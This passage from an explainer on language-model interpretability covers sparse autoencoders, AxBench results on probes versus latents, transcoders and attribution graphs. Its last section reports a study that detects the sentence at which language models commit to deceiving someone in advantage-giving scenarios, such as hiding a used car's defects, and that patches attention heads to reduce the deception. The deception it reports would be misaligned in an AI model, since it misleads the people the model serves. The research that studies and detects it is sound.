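- The encoder multiplies the activations by a table of weights, adds a constant for each result and sets small results to zero. This gives a long list of numbers, called latents, most of which are zero for any one token.
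- The decoder multiplies each latent by its own direction and adds everything up, to reconstruct the original activations.

Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the number of nonzero latents. The network has many more latents than activations, so each latent can specialise in one concept. Researchers usually call the latents "features" because they are meant to have the same role as floor area and age in the rent formula. Training doesn't name the latents, so a person or another language model has to read the texts that activate each one and write a description.

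The earlier example of superposition, in which two neurons held the concepts rent, weather and football, already had a simple encoder. For a text about rent and weather, the activations were 0.5 and 0.87 and the latents were 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If the decoder uses the same directions, it adds half of (1, 0) to half of (−0.5, 0.87) and gets 0.25 and 0.43. The other half of each activation is missing. A trained autoencoder would reconstruct this case better, but real ones also leave an error:

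error = original activations − reconstruction

When researchers steer with an autoencoder, they often change one latent, decode the result and add back the reconstruction error, so that the model keeps the part of the activation that the latents don't capture. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes this procedure and applies Haufe's argument to the encoder and decoder. The encoder's weights form a detector and may include suppressors, so the decoder's directions better describe what a latent represents.

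### Do latents beat plain probes?

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on 500 concepts in two sizes of the language model Gemma 2. For steering, a language model rated whether each output contained the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The combined score runs from 0 to 2 and is 0 if the output fails any of the three criteria.

| Method | Detection (ROC-AUC) | Steering score |
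|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| One direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Logistic regression on word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |

Choosing latents with labelled examples instead of by their descriptions raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so many of the descriptions were evidently poor. Even then, the latents were no better than plain probes at detection and barely better than counting words. Word counts did well, which suggests that most of these concepts were easy to recognise from vocabulary. That may also be why the difference of means detected them as well as the probe did. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that automatic descriptions tend to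 focus on single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. Their benchmark therefore provides little evidence about whether latents would help with a concept that has no typical words.

The steering results are less one-sided, because the latents did better than the probe but worse than the difference of means. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that the benchmark underestimated the latents. They matched latents in the larger Gemma model to the tags that users had given their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept only latents that also had a measurable influence on the output. The selected latents steered nearly as well as LoRA, a light form of retraining that scored 0.615 in AxBench, but not as well as a prompt. However, they kept at most 50 pairs of latents and tags in each run and chose a separate strength for every pair. Their results show that an autoencoder contains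 some latents that steer well and that labelled data can find them, but not that a typical latent steers well.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the network but not how the network computes the next ones. A transcoder also has an encoder and a decoder, but it learns to predict the output of a layer's block of neurons from that block's input. Researchers can replace the neurons with the transcoder and trace how one latent affects another.

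Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, used this idea in 2025 for its attribution graphs, described in *Circuit Tracing*. The latents of its transcoders can write to all later layers. For one prompt, the method freezes the attention percentages and the factors that rescale the activations at the values they had when the original model processed that prompt. With these fixed, the paths from one latent to the next contain only multiplication by constants and addition, so

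contribution = activation of the earlier latent × weight of the path to the later latent

This has the same form as the 12 × 65 for floor area in the rent formula. Suppose a latent for water has an activation of 2 at "river" in "river bank". Its path to a latent at "bank" would have a weight of 1.5 if all the attention went to "river". With 80% of the attention, the weight is 1.2 and the contribution is 2.4. In a prompt where only 30% of the attention goes to "river", the weight is 0.45 and the same activation contributes 0.9. A graph's weights are therefore coefficients for one prompt only. The graph also doesn't show why 80% of the attention went to "river", because the method holds that number fixed.

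The contributions add up exactly only because each graph includes error terms. An error term is the difference between what the original neurons computed for the prompt and what the transcoder predicted. It appears in the graph as an extra source of contributions, with no description and nothing leading into it. Without the error terms, a model built with Anthropic's best transcoder gave the same most likely next token as the original model in only about half of cases.

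Anthropic also built graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku with a transcoder of 30 million latents. Its researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, a graph describes the replacement model and may not describe the original, so the researchers tested their interpretations by changing the corresponding activations in the original model.

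### A tree model that predicts deception

Tree models can use a language model's activations too. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, used XGBoost to predict the sentence at which a model commits to deceiving someone. They placed four language models in five situations where deception is advantageous, such as selling a used car with hidden defects. They generated 50 continuations after each selected sentence of a model's written reasoning and counted how many ended in deception. A sentence counted as a commitment if adding it raised this share by more than 30 percentage points.

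XGBoost learned from four of the situations and had to predict commitments in the fifth. Its features were word frequencies, activations from the last layer, or summaries of where the model directed its attention and how this changed from one sentence to the next:

| Language model | Words of the sentence | Activations | Attention | Attention and compressed activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.482 | 0.645 | 0.673 | 0.708 |
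| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 0.491 | 0.705 | 0.641 | 0.701 |
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 0.544 | 0.714 | 0.729 | 0.755 |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 0.542 | 0.653 | 0.707 | 0.728 |

These are ROC-AUCs, so the word frequencies were nearly useless in a new situation and the activations were moderately useful. The labels are also imperfect. In a maze game, for example, any advice that doesn't lead along a shortest route counts as deception, even if it is an honest mistake.

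Features that measure a change in attention between sentences dominated XGBoost's importance ranking. The ranking shows which features helped XGBoost, a classifier the researchers added, make its predictions. It has the usual problems with correlated features, since many of them summarize the same attention percentages. The language model never receives these features and could be responding to something else that changes at the same time.

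A tree model's importance ranking of the raw activations would be even harder to interpret. Unlike a probe's direction, the ranking could change if the activations were rewritten as sums and differences, because different splits would be available to the trees.

Merrill and Srivastava therefore ran a separate experiment on the language models. Each layer has several heads, which compute attention in parallel. They used the card game, one of the five situations, to select 0.8% to 8.3% of a model's heads, and replaced these heads' activations during the deceptive sentence with activations from an honest continuation. In the other four situations, this reduced the average probability of the deceptive sentence's tokens by 31% to 77%, while replacing randomly chosen heads usually reduced it by less than 15%. This is evidence that the selected heads influence deception. But they selected the heads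 by estimating how much each replacement would change the language model's output, and didn't use XGBoost's importances, so the experiment doesn't test whether the highest-ranked features matter to the language model.
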